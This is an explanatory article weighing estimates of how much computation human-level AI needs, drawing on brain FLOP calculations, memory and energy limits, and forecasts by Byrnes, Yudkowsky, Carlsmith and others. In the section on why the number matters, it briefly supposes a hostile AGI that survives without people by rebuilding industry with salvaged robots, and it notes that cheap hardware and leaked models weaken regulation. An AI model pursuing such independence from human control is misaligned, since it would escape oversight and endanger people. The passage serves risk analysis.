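# Is intelligence computationally cheap?

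## What does it mean to say that intelligence is computationally cheap?

The question of whether intelligence is computationally cheap concerns how much arithmetic a machine has to do to think as well as a person. Some researchers think an ordinary home computer could do enough, if someone found the right program. Others expect that it would take a supercomputer, or several. Estimates differ by a factor of about a trillion.

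"Intelligence" in this dispute means general intelligence, the ability to work out how to do things that one's makers and teachers never covered, up to and including original science. A chess program lacks it because it can do only what its programmers built it to do. Humans have it, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain that got people through life on the savannah also got them agriculture and space flight without any redesign. An artificial system with general intelligence at or above the human level is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Where to set the human level is a matter of taste, and writers set it differently. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) sets it very high, at the ability to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did.

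The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two real numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine performs each second. These numbers range from thousands to quintillions, so people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A machine that does 10^14 FLOP/s is six orders of magnitude faster than one that does 10^8. The slower machine would take about eleven and a half days to do what the faster one does in a second.

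### Four costs under one word

"Cheap" can refer to at least four things here, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

Running compute is the computation per second that a finished mind needs to think at human speed. Training compute is the total computation that a learning system uses to get from its starting state to competence. Search compute is the computation that evolution or a community of researchers uses to find the design of that learning system. Description length is the number of bits it takes to write the program down, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

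Chess shows how widely these measures can diverge. In principle, a program could play perfectly by trying every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. A student could write this program in an afternoon, it would fit on a page or two, and it needs no training. It scores about as low as a program can on three of the four measures, yet no computer will ever finish choosing its first move, because there are far more possible games of chess than atoms in the observable universe. A table listing the best move in every position would play equally well with a single lookup per move, but its description would run to more than 10^40 entries, each of which somebody would have to work out.

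Real AI systems show the same pattern, less extremely. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on how small a computer would have to be for safety, includes a guess that 64 kilobytes of machine code would be more than enough to train and run a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. That is a very short program, but it is only the learner before it has learned anything. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion learned parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The trained system is about ten million times longer than the code that could have produced it, and most of the difference is a record of what training extracted from the data. So "intelligence has a short description" could be true of the learner and false of the trained system, and either way we couldn't work out from it how much the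 electricity would cost.

The computation needed to run an intelligence is also a poor guide to the computation needed to train it. Byrnes notes that a brain uses about twenty times as much computation developing from a newborn's into a competent twenty-year-old engineer's as it then uses in a year of work. He compares this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. The two ratios differ by seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes admits that he has no great explanation for the gap. The factor of twenty leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution spent finding the newborn's brain design, which belong under search rather than training.

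### The claims on one scale

The boldest claim about how little computation intelligence needs to run comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a typed conversation dated 4 October 2021 in MIRI's index, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware by working only on algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably do "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982, possibly with worse fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". Ngo then asked what human researchers could do in about a decade. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually levelled off at AGI on a home computer from 1995, and that getting fairly close might take a hundred years or a thousand. He does not answer the question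 about the decade in the transcript.

These are hedged remarks in a chat, and it would be unfair to treat them as a worked-out estimate. Byrnes, who is sympathetic to the general idea, knew of no written justification for them, and he cites a critic who thinks a 286 is too slow even to keep up with a video feed. Yudkowsky comes closest to an argument earlier in the same conversation, where he says that anyone who knows how bodies and computers use energy can see that the steps involved are so different that one's energy use is no guide to the other's. He expects the same to hold for computation. If he is right, that is a reason to distrust estimates based on the brain, but not a reason to think a 286 would be enough.

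Byrnes makes a weaker claim and gives far more detail. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top consumer graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. The card performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both probabilities assume that people have had about three years to improve the algorithm after the method became widely known. He bases them on an estimate of the brain's computation, for which he thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough.

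In June 2024 he added corrections and said that he still stood by the headline numbers. One correction deserves more attention than he gives it. He had argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this to "at most about 100" after a reader reminded him of people with prodigious memories. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so his original argument that everything would fit on the card with room to spare no longer holds at the top of his range, though he expects engineers to find ways around any memory bottleneck. A scale in FLOP/s doesn't measure memory, so it can't show this kind of problem.

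The high figure comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. One of its questions is how much computation a human-level AGI will need five years after the first one is demonstrated. When Byrnes looked in early 2023, the median answer from 108 people was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In the comments, he found only one specific argument for such a large number, based on the physical minimum of energy that computing requires.

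Comparing these on one scale also requires estimates for the two old computers. A 12.5-megahertz 286 with a companion chip for floating-point arithmetic performed about 10^5 FLOP/s. Whole-number arithmetic was about ten times faster, so this figure is uncertain by an order of magnitude. For 1995, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* equates desktops of the late 1990s with the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer that performed 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. A 1995 machine would have been somewhat slower, so 10^8 is a fair rough estimate.

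| Hardware | Who finds the program, and when | FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude above the 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 286 (Yudkowsky) | A superintelligence | about 10^5 | 0 |
| 1995 home computer (Yudkowsky) | People, after 100 to 1,000 years | about 10^8 | 3 |
| One RTX 4090 (Byrnes) | People, about 3 years after the method is widely known | 8.3 × 10^13 | 9 |
| Metaculus median, early 2023 | People, 5 years after the first AGI | 3 × 10^17 | 12.5 |

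The gaming card is about six orders of magnitude faster than the 1995 computer. The Metaculus median is another three and a half orders of magnitude higher, equivalent to about 3,600 of Byrnes's cards running together. If the median is right, one card would need an hour to do the computation for one second of thought, and the 1995 computer would need close to a century.

The second column matters as much as the third. Yudkowsky's figures concern how little computation a mind could need after an enormous search, whether by a superintelligence or by centuries of human research. The Metaculus question concerns what people will have managed five years in. Both answers could be right, since a mind could need 3,600 graphics cards at first and only a computer that is obsolete today by the year 3000. Intelligence could therefore be computationally cheap in Yudkowsky's sense even if it took a great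 deal of computation or research to find.

Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters do disagree, because they are talking about roughly the same stage of development. Byrnes's von Neumann standard is much higher than the one in the Metaculus question, so one would expect his figure to be larger, but it is smaller. He guesses that the forecasters assumed no important new algorithms, or else that a huge language model might pass their easier test by brute force, while reaching the level of a von Neumann would still require a different method. If the second guess is right, the two figures describe different kinds of machine, and the more capable one needs less computation.

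By June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he had gone further and expected about one consumer graphics card to be enough to train an AGI from scratch as well as to run it. He also expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which is a claim about description length, and thinks that once a system built on it does anything impressive, zero to thirty person-years of further research will take it past human ability. On his view, intelligence is cheap in nearly every sense. The exception is the search for the core, which by his account has already taken decades of work and billions of dollars without success.

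The estimates at either end have so little derivation behind them that something else may be producing them. One possibility is the typical-mind fallacy, the assumption that other minds work the way one's own seems to, as when a person who thinks in pictures assumes that everyone does. Some people suspect that this fallacy distorts estimates of how much computation intelligence requires. Someone whose ideas seem to come suddenly may conclude that thinking takes little work, while someone who mostly remembers the effort may conclude that it takes a lot.

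### Why the number matters

Byrnes gives four reasons to care about how much computing power an AGI needs. First, if it needs thousands of high-end chips in one place, governments can hope to find and regulate those sites, but about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had reportedly been sold when he wrote, mostly to gamers. Those cards could run 130,000 AGIs by his estimate, or 36 by the Metaculus estimate. Second, the amount of computing power needed affects whether a hostile AGI could survive without people. He imagines one rebuilding industry with robots made from salvaged car parts, but concedes that this scenario basically fails if controlling each robot takes ten thousand high-end chips. Third, some people dismiss AGI because they think running it would take an impossible amount of hardware and electricity, and they are wrong if his estimate is even roughly correct. Fourth, there is a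 "compute overhang", the stock of chips that already exists when somebody finds the algorithm and that could start running it almost at once. This stock grows every year, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would mean a smaller overhang. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that argument because, by his estimate, the overhang is already vast.

Byrnes doubts that the machine to worry about is a first AGI so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest cluster in the world. People do far more tinkering on small machines than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group could well stumble on a much better algorithm first. His argument depends on tinkering being enough to find such an algorithm, which is a claim about how much search is needed and requires its own defence.

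In his view, an expensive training run would not restore much control either. Trained models leak sooner or later, and whoever gets a copy pays only to run it and perhaps to adjust it. The protection from expensive training therefore depends on how long developers can keep their models from being stolen. After a theft, the number of people who can use the model depends on how much it costs to run.

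## How much computation does a human brain perform?

The human brain is the only thing that everyone agrees has human-level general intelligence, so people who want to know how much computation such intelligence requires usually start there. The amount a brain performs is enough to run a mind, so it is an upper bound on the minimum needed.

The brain works by chemistry and voltage rather than floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count its FLOP/s, but people can estimate how many FLOP/s would let a computer do everything a brain does, equally well. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the brain to a steel bridge, studied by someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has no other bridge to learn from. They could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel and conclude that 100,000 is plenty, but they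 still wouldn't know how few a better engineer would need.

This bound assumes that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can in principle do whatever the brain does. It also assumes that someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create, and that the machine has enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy. The bound concerns only the output for a given input, so it has no bearing on whether the machine would be conscious.

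Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did this work for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. He warns that neuroscience has no consensus on the question and that the experts he reached may lean towards low estimates. Even the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is poorly understood. Biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

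Carlsmith uses four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. The functional method takes the computation that computers need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method derives a ceiling from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from how much information the brain moves. He puts the most weight on the mechanistic method.

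### Counting the signals

A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical spike runs down its axon, a long output fibre, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each synapse releases chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push depends on the synapse's strength, or weight, and the receiving neuron fires if its voltage rises far enough.

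So the first step is to count how often a spike arrives at a synapse, and the second is to decide how much arithmetic each arrival is worth:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second
- 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many earlier estimates, which assumed something like 100 spikes per second. The lower rate is based partly on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie. Spikes take energy, and Lennie worked out from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, probably because they pick up the most active cells.

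The low figure of 1 FLOP per arrival comes from the simplest model of a synapse. A spike either arrives or it doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't need to be precise, since one study estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for a more complicated model, in which the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. One engineer allowed 40 FLOP for that, and the rest is a margin for whatever else the simple model misses.

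Learning requires additional computation because synapses change strength with experience. Carlsmith adds 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal arriving at a synapse, which leaves the total in the same range. Many of the changes are slow, and the standard learning method for artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them. He still counts learning among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, the pores that let charge into a cell, which far outnumber synapses.

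Carlsmith adds no computation for the brain's other signalling, such as hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, or the activity of glia, the non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons. The chemicals are slow and affect whole groups of cells at once. Glia do seem to process some information, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% of a neuron's energy, so glia probably don't do most of the brain's computation.

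Whether to count computation at synapses between spikes matters more than any of the factors above. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond has to make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and this figure must then be multiplied by the number of operations per update. In the simple picture, nothing changes at a synapse between spikes, so the extra updates are unnecessary. If something important does happen there between spikes, an estimate that counts only spikes could be several orders of magnitude too low.

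### How much does one neuron do?

The estimate so far leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. This could be similar to the amount needed for the synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but they need computation only when neurons fire, which is about once a second or less, while a computer may have to check each neuron every millisecond. How close the two amounts are depends on how complicated a neuron is.

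The units in artificial neural networks add up their inputs and apply a simple function to the total. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that can produce their own spikes. So two signals arriving close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same two signals on separate branches. In live rats, one group recorded spikes in the dendrites five to ten times as often as in the cell body.

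In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence that individual neurons are complicated. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the model, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one neuron. If every neuron in the brain needed that much, the total would be about two million times his central estimate for the brain.

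| How a computer models each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

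Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model a decent default and Hodgkin–Huxley already overkill, so he thinks the last row is at least four orders of magnitude too high, and he has some good reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper limit and thought someone might find a smaller one. They were predicting exact voltages and spike times, which may not matter to what the brain does. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but couldn't be used as one.

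Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a living neuron to do something such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. If that worked, it would be strong evidence that the simple models leave out most of what neurons do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work.

There is also evidence that a neuron does only somewhat more computation than a weighted sum. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used simpler models to predict the firing of another detailed model neuron. A weighted sum passed through one simple function accounted for 82% of the variation, and adding a single layer of dendritic subunits raised that to 94%.

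Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave Carlsmith a more general argument. Dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron can't have more branches than inputs. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and transforming a total takes 10, then adding all the inputs and transforming the sum takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead go to ten branches that each add up 100 of them and transform the result, the branches require 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP, and combining their outputs in the cell body takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the computation rises only about elevenfold.

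This argument works only if the computer already processes every input at every time step. In Carlsmith's lower estimate, each incoming spike takes 1 FLOP, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second needs about 1 FLOP per millisecond. Updating a hundred branches every millisecond could raise that a hundredfold or more. So the tree argument limits how complicated dendrites can be, but the low end of the range could still be too low.

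### Why Byrnes's figure is lower

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers the inputs to Carlsmith's calculation and reaches 10^14 FLOP/s, which he regards as very conservative. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15. He says the larger number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounds up several times and assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and 1 FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse to 100. For the FLOP figure, he cites a paper in which dendrites do little more than some ANDs and ORs.

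He then divides by roughly another 100, "stating this without justification", to account for the difference between simulating neurons and running the same learning algorithm directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, but this would take at least thousands of times longer. In December 2025 he added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful emulator to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with less exact emulators.

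Reproducing the exact behaviour of hardware can take far more computation than doing the job the hardware does. This is a good reason not to base the estimate on Hodgkin–Huxley models, but a weaker reason to go below 1 FLOP per spike arrival, since that budget already leaves out nearly all the biology and counts only one addition.

The 10^14 FLOP/s estimate also depends on the discount more than it first appears to. Byrnes's count of arrivals reaches at most 10^14 FLOP/s without any discount, but it leaves out the computation needed to work out when neurons fire. Dividing 10^14 FLOP/s among 10^11 neurons gives each one 1,000 FLOP/s, while the Izhikevich model needs 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. So 10^14 FLOP/s is enough only if simpler units will do, or if programmers can skip the individual neurons and directly code what groups of them achieve. Both are plausible, and artificial networks do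 a great deal with very simple units. But the estimate rests on an assumption about how much of the biology is dispensable, and shouldn't be read as a measurement of the brain.

### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina, whose job he already knew how to program, to avoid the question of what neurons do. The retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion and sends the results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec estimated that it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina,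 which gives 10^14 instructions per second for a whole brain.

Moravec's estimate matches Byrnes's and was reached by a completely different method, but the agreement is less encouraging because his result depends on scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume. His figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 10^12. Neither scaling is obviously better, and the brain's other tissue may do more computation per neuron or per cubic millimetre than the retina.

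One hundred instructions may also be too few to capture what the retina does for each fibre. More recent models that predict the retina's output from natural images are deep networks, and Carlsmith estimates that models like these need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million output cells needed its own model, the retina alone would take at least 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. As with the seven-layer network, though, there may be models that need far less computation than any found so far.

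Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent way to measure that efficiency. An efficiency of one in three thousand would have sounded just as plausible and implied a brain a hundred times more powerful.

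The communication method has a similar weakness. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how much traffic the brain's connections carry and compared it with supercomputers, whose traffic and arithmetic are both known. If brains had the same ratio of arithmetic to traffic, they would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But brains are mostly wiring and may well carry much more traffic per calculation than supercomputers do, so the method may well overestimate their arithmetic. Carlsmith had not vetted these numbers and mentions them mainly to encourage more work.

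### What the energy supply can tell us

Physics sets a minimum on the energy it takes to erase information. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so even if it spent all of its energy on erasing bits at the minimum price, it could erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 per second. (The researcher Anders Sandberg published a figure of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, using a lower energy per bit.)

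Turning this into a ceiling on FLOP/s also requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every operation's worth of useful work. A computation that erases nothing has no such minimum energy requirement, at least in principle. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but he thinks the required computation is unlikely to exceed this ceiling.

This is only an upper bound, though. Some people expect evolution to have pushed the brain close to the limit, which would mean that it performs something like 10^20 operations per second. This was the one specific argument for a high number that Byrnes found in the comments on the Metaculus question. He replies that an axon uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, even though moving a bit erases no information. A single spike in the cortex releases about 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. Near the limit, that energy would be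 enough for millions of FLOP per spike, and he sees no sign that the brain does that much computation.

Measurements support his view. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives about 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second. That is close to the range Carlsmith got by counting synapses, though the comparison is crude because a bit isn't a FLOP.

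Jacob Cannell nevertheless argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the practical limits on energy for something its size. He points out that the textbook minimum applies only to a switch that is wrong half the time or infinitely slow. Reliable switching takes up to about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times more. He estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the synapses need about the same again. The synapse estimate assumes that the more precise synapses perform 8-bit multiplications, each of which takes about 100,000 charge carriers because electrical charges are noisy. Together, these minimums come to roughly 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he allows for the brain.

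Cannell and Laughlin can both be right, because they use different minimums. Laughlin's is the minimum energy for a bit, while Cannell's is the minimum energy for performing the brain's own operations, at the brain's precision and over the brain's wiring. If Cannell is right, engineers won't be able to build an artificial brain of the same design and size that uses much less energy than the original, and running the artificial one a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts. But we would still know little about how many of those operations thinking requires. Cannell says that whether the brain is wired efficiently is a separate question about circuits and algorithms.

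### How much does a brain store?

A machine also has to store what the mind knows, and estimates of how much memory this takes differ even in what they measure. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. Byrnes initially estimated that an adult brain holds 10 gigabytes of information or less. Ten gigabytes is one ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

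Byrnes reached this estimate by comparing brains with language models. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores knowledge that a 2022 language model also contained, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. Ten times that is 10^11 bits, or a little over 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and Byrnes thought that rate was, if anything, too high.

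He raised the figure to 100 gigabytes because of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. As well-compressed English text, those books would take up only about 3 gigabytes, which fits within the original estimate. But Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows whether Peek was storing words or something closer to pictures of the pages. The new figure is more a cautious allowance for this uncertainty than a fresh calculation.

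Even at 100 gigabytes, the brain would have about a hundred synapses for every bit of knowledge. Byrnes offers a few explanations. The part of the cortex that first handles vision consists of many small patches, each covering a different part of the scene, and each probably has to learn separately what an edge looks like. A computer could store that information once and reuse it. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

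In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes adds that he had been sloppy about the difference between how much a system could store and how much it has usefully stored. A neural network with 10^11 randomly set parameters, then trained on a single word, has room for an enormous amount of information but has usefully stored almost none. Byrnes suspects that the spare room is important for learning. A brain may be tracking a huge number of half-formed hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case the evidence for one of them builds up. This would fit the common experience in machine learning that training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one.

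If so, the small figure of 10 or 100 gigabytes is right for a mind that has finished learning. But an AGI has to keep learning and may also need much of the spare capacity, so that figure could be too low for running one, even if it accurately estimates how much a person knows.

Cannell thinks memory is the real obstacle. He estimates that a single graphics chip from 2021 can do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. He told Byrnes that fitting the brain's knowledge into less memory would increase the computation needed to use it.

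Byrnes answers that brains don't seem to get more out of each FLOP than compactly stored language models do. A pass through GPT-3 and back takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. Suppose the whole cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, and a tenth of it does comparable work and has a thought every 0.3 seconds. Each thought then takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much. This comparison depends on treating one pass through GPT-3 as roughly equivalent to one human thought, which is true only very loosely. Byrnes also lowered his probabilities a little after Cannell's criticism.

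## Could a machine think as well as a person with less computation than a brain?

A brain performs enough computation for human-level intelligence, but a machine might need much less. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes estimates, then Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer would have to match a person with about a millionth of the brain's computation per second, and his 286 with about a billionth. Byrnes's own claim about gaming cards requires almost no reduction.

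### Brains did not evolve to do science

Organised science is a few centuries old, too recent for natural selection to have adapted brains to it. A mind designed for science might therefore do the same research with less computation. Christiano made this argument in 2018, in remarks that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any human, though people once thought chess took all of a person's intelligence. Science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. He therefore found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would badly outcompete people at both. A crow's brain weighs roughly a hundredth as much as a human's, so if computation is proportional to brain weight,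 such a mind would need about a hundredth of the computation.

Byrnes checked the insect comparison using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. He thinks its neural network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But these figures compare storage, not computation. AlphaZero's network reuses most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so with 50 million parameters it could take around 6 × 10^9 FLOP to assess one position, and the program assesses many positions before each move. A bee's synapses perform only 10^9 FLOP/s, assuming one spike per second and 1 FLOP per spike. Conventional chess programs are better evidence for Christiano, because at least one can play at world-champion level on a 1990s home computer that performs fewer operations per second than the bee's synapses.

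Byrnes doubts that designing an AGI for science would reduce the computation it needs by orders of magnitude. When people propose better ways to structure intelligence, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or that the brain's way is better. Leaving out smell and other abilities that an AGI wouldn't need might halve the computation. He thinks the reduction could be larger, though he is uncertain, because evolution presumably didn't find the best brain layout for science.

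A reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by Cannell (2023), pointed out that Einstein achieved far more in science than an average person without any extra computation, and asked why software couldn't achieve even more in the same way. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability. He added that ability seems to level off, since he sees no sign that any of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived was ten times as able as von Neumann.

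That is decent evidence about how far the human design can go but weak evidence about other designs. Einstein shows that two minds with similar amounts of computation can produce very different amounts of science. But this doesn't lower Byrnes's estimate, because he already uses von Neumann as his standard, and von Neumann's brain presumably did about as much computation as anyone else's.

### Doing the brain's job without copying it

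A machine could also save computation by using the brain's methods without simulating its cells. Suppose the chip in Byrnes's pocket calculator example has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock cycles to do one multiplication. A laptop that simulates the chip by updating every transistor at every cycle makes 5 million updates to get an answer it could compute directly in a few cycles of its own. The simulation takes about a million times as much work as the direct multiplication.

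Less exact simulations need less computation. A nearly perfect Super Nintendo emulator needed a PC with about 1,000 times the console's clock speed, while emulators that were good enough needed about eight times. The less exact emulators got some pixels wrong and required patches for particular games. A program called DICE simulates very old games transistor by transistor. In 2011, even the fastest computer available was too slow to run *Pong*, a table-tennis game from 1972, at full speed in DICE.

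Byrnes's figure of one addition per spike is already closer to the loose emulators than to DICE, so if the factor of eight applies here, programming the brain's methods directly might reduce the computation by another order of magnitude, rather than the two that Byrnes assumes. That factor comes from only one games console, though, so it is weak evidence.

The calculator example also assumes that the programmer knows what the chip is calculating. Nobody knows this about the brain in enough detail to be sure what to leave out. Byrnes's biggest doubt about his own conclusion is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with scale. He also considers that they might find a method with many useless parts. This happened with "attention", a technique that lets a neural network weigh different parts of its input. Researchers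 combined it with other components until a 2017 paper showed that those components were unnecessary. Byrnes thinks somebody would probably remove the useless parts within three years.

Chips also have overheads. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second, but that matching it would take perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on hardware that does dense arithmetic. Most synapses are inactive at any given moment, but such hardware still does the multiplications by zero that represent them. This increase would cancel out the reduction Byrnes makes for not simulating neurons.

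### Are neurons a wasteful way to compute?

Yudkowsky thinks brains compute very inefficiently. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) quotes a late 2021 passage in which Yudkowsky compares neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes fuel for cells. The enzyme has existed for more than 1.5 billion years and may be close to perfectly efficient. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy for its computation. The brain's software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons are, so he expects it also to be less than 1% efficient.

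Cannell thinks this is wrong even about energy. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, a millionth of that energy would leave about 1 electronvolt per operation. That is roughly what one reliable switch requires, but a synaptic operation involves at least reading a value from memory, multiplying and writing a value back. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might get below this limit, but he expects them to be huge, fragile or otherwise impractical. He adds that a design can be far from a theoretical limit and still be good, just as cars are efficient transport even though they travel far below the speed of light.

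The energy dispute has little bearing on how much computation thinking requires. A better material could reduce the machine's electricity use, but the machine would still have to do the computation that the same number of spikes does in a brain.

Yudkowsky's other argument, about speed, is more relevant. Neurons can perform only about 100 sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform billions. Some tasks take far fewer total operations when they are done in many sequential steps instead of a few parallel ones. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion names, a computer can check the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, finishing after about 30 comparisons. A system that has to finish in one step must compare all billion names at once.

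Cannell replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it executes one instruction at a time, and that the most successful AI systems are highly parallel. This is a good reason for engineers to build parallel systems, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about the number of operations required, not how fully a chip is used. But Yudkowsky gives no example from thinking itself. Nobody has shown that much of thinking resembles searching a sorted list, and even if it does, a brain taking 100 steps per second could make 30 comparisons in 0.3 seconds.

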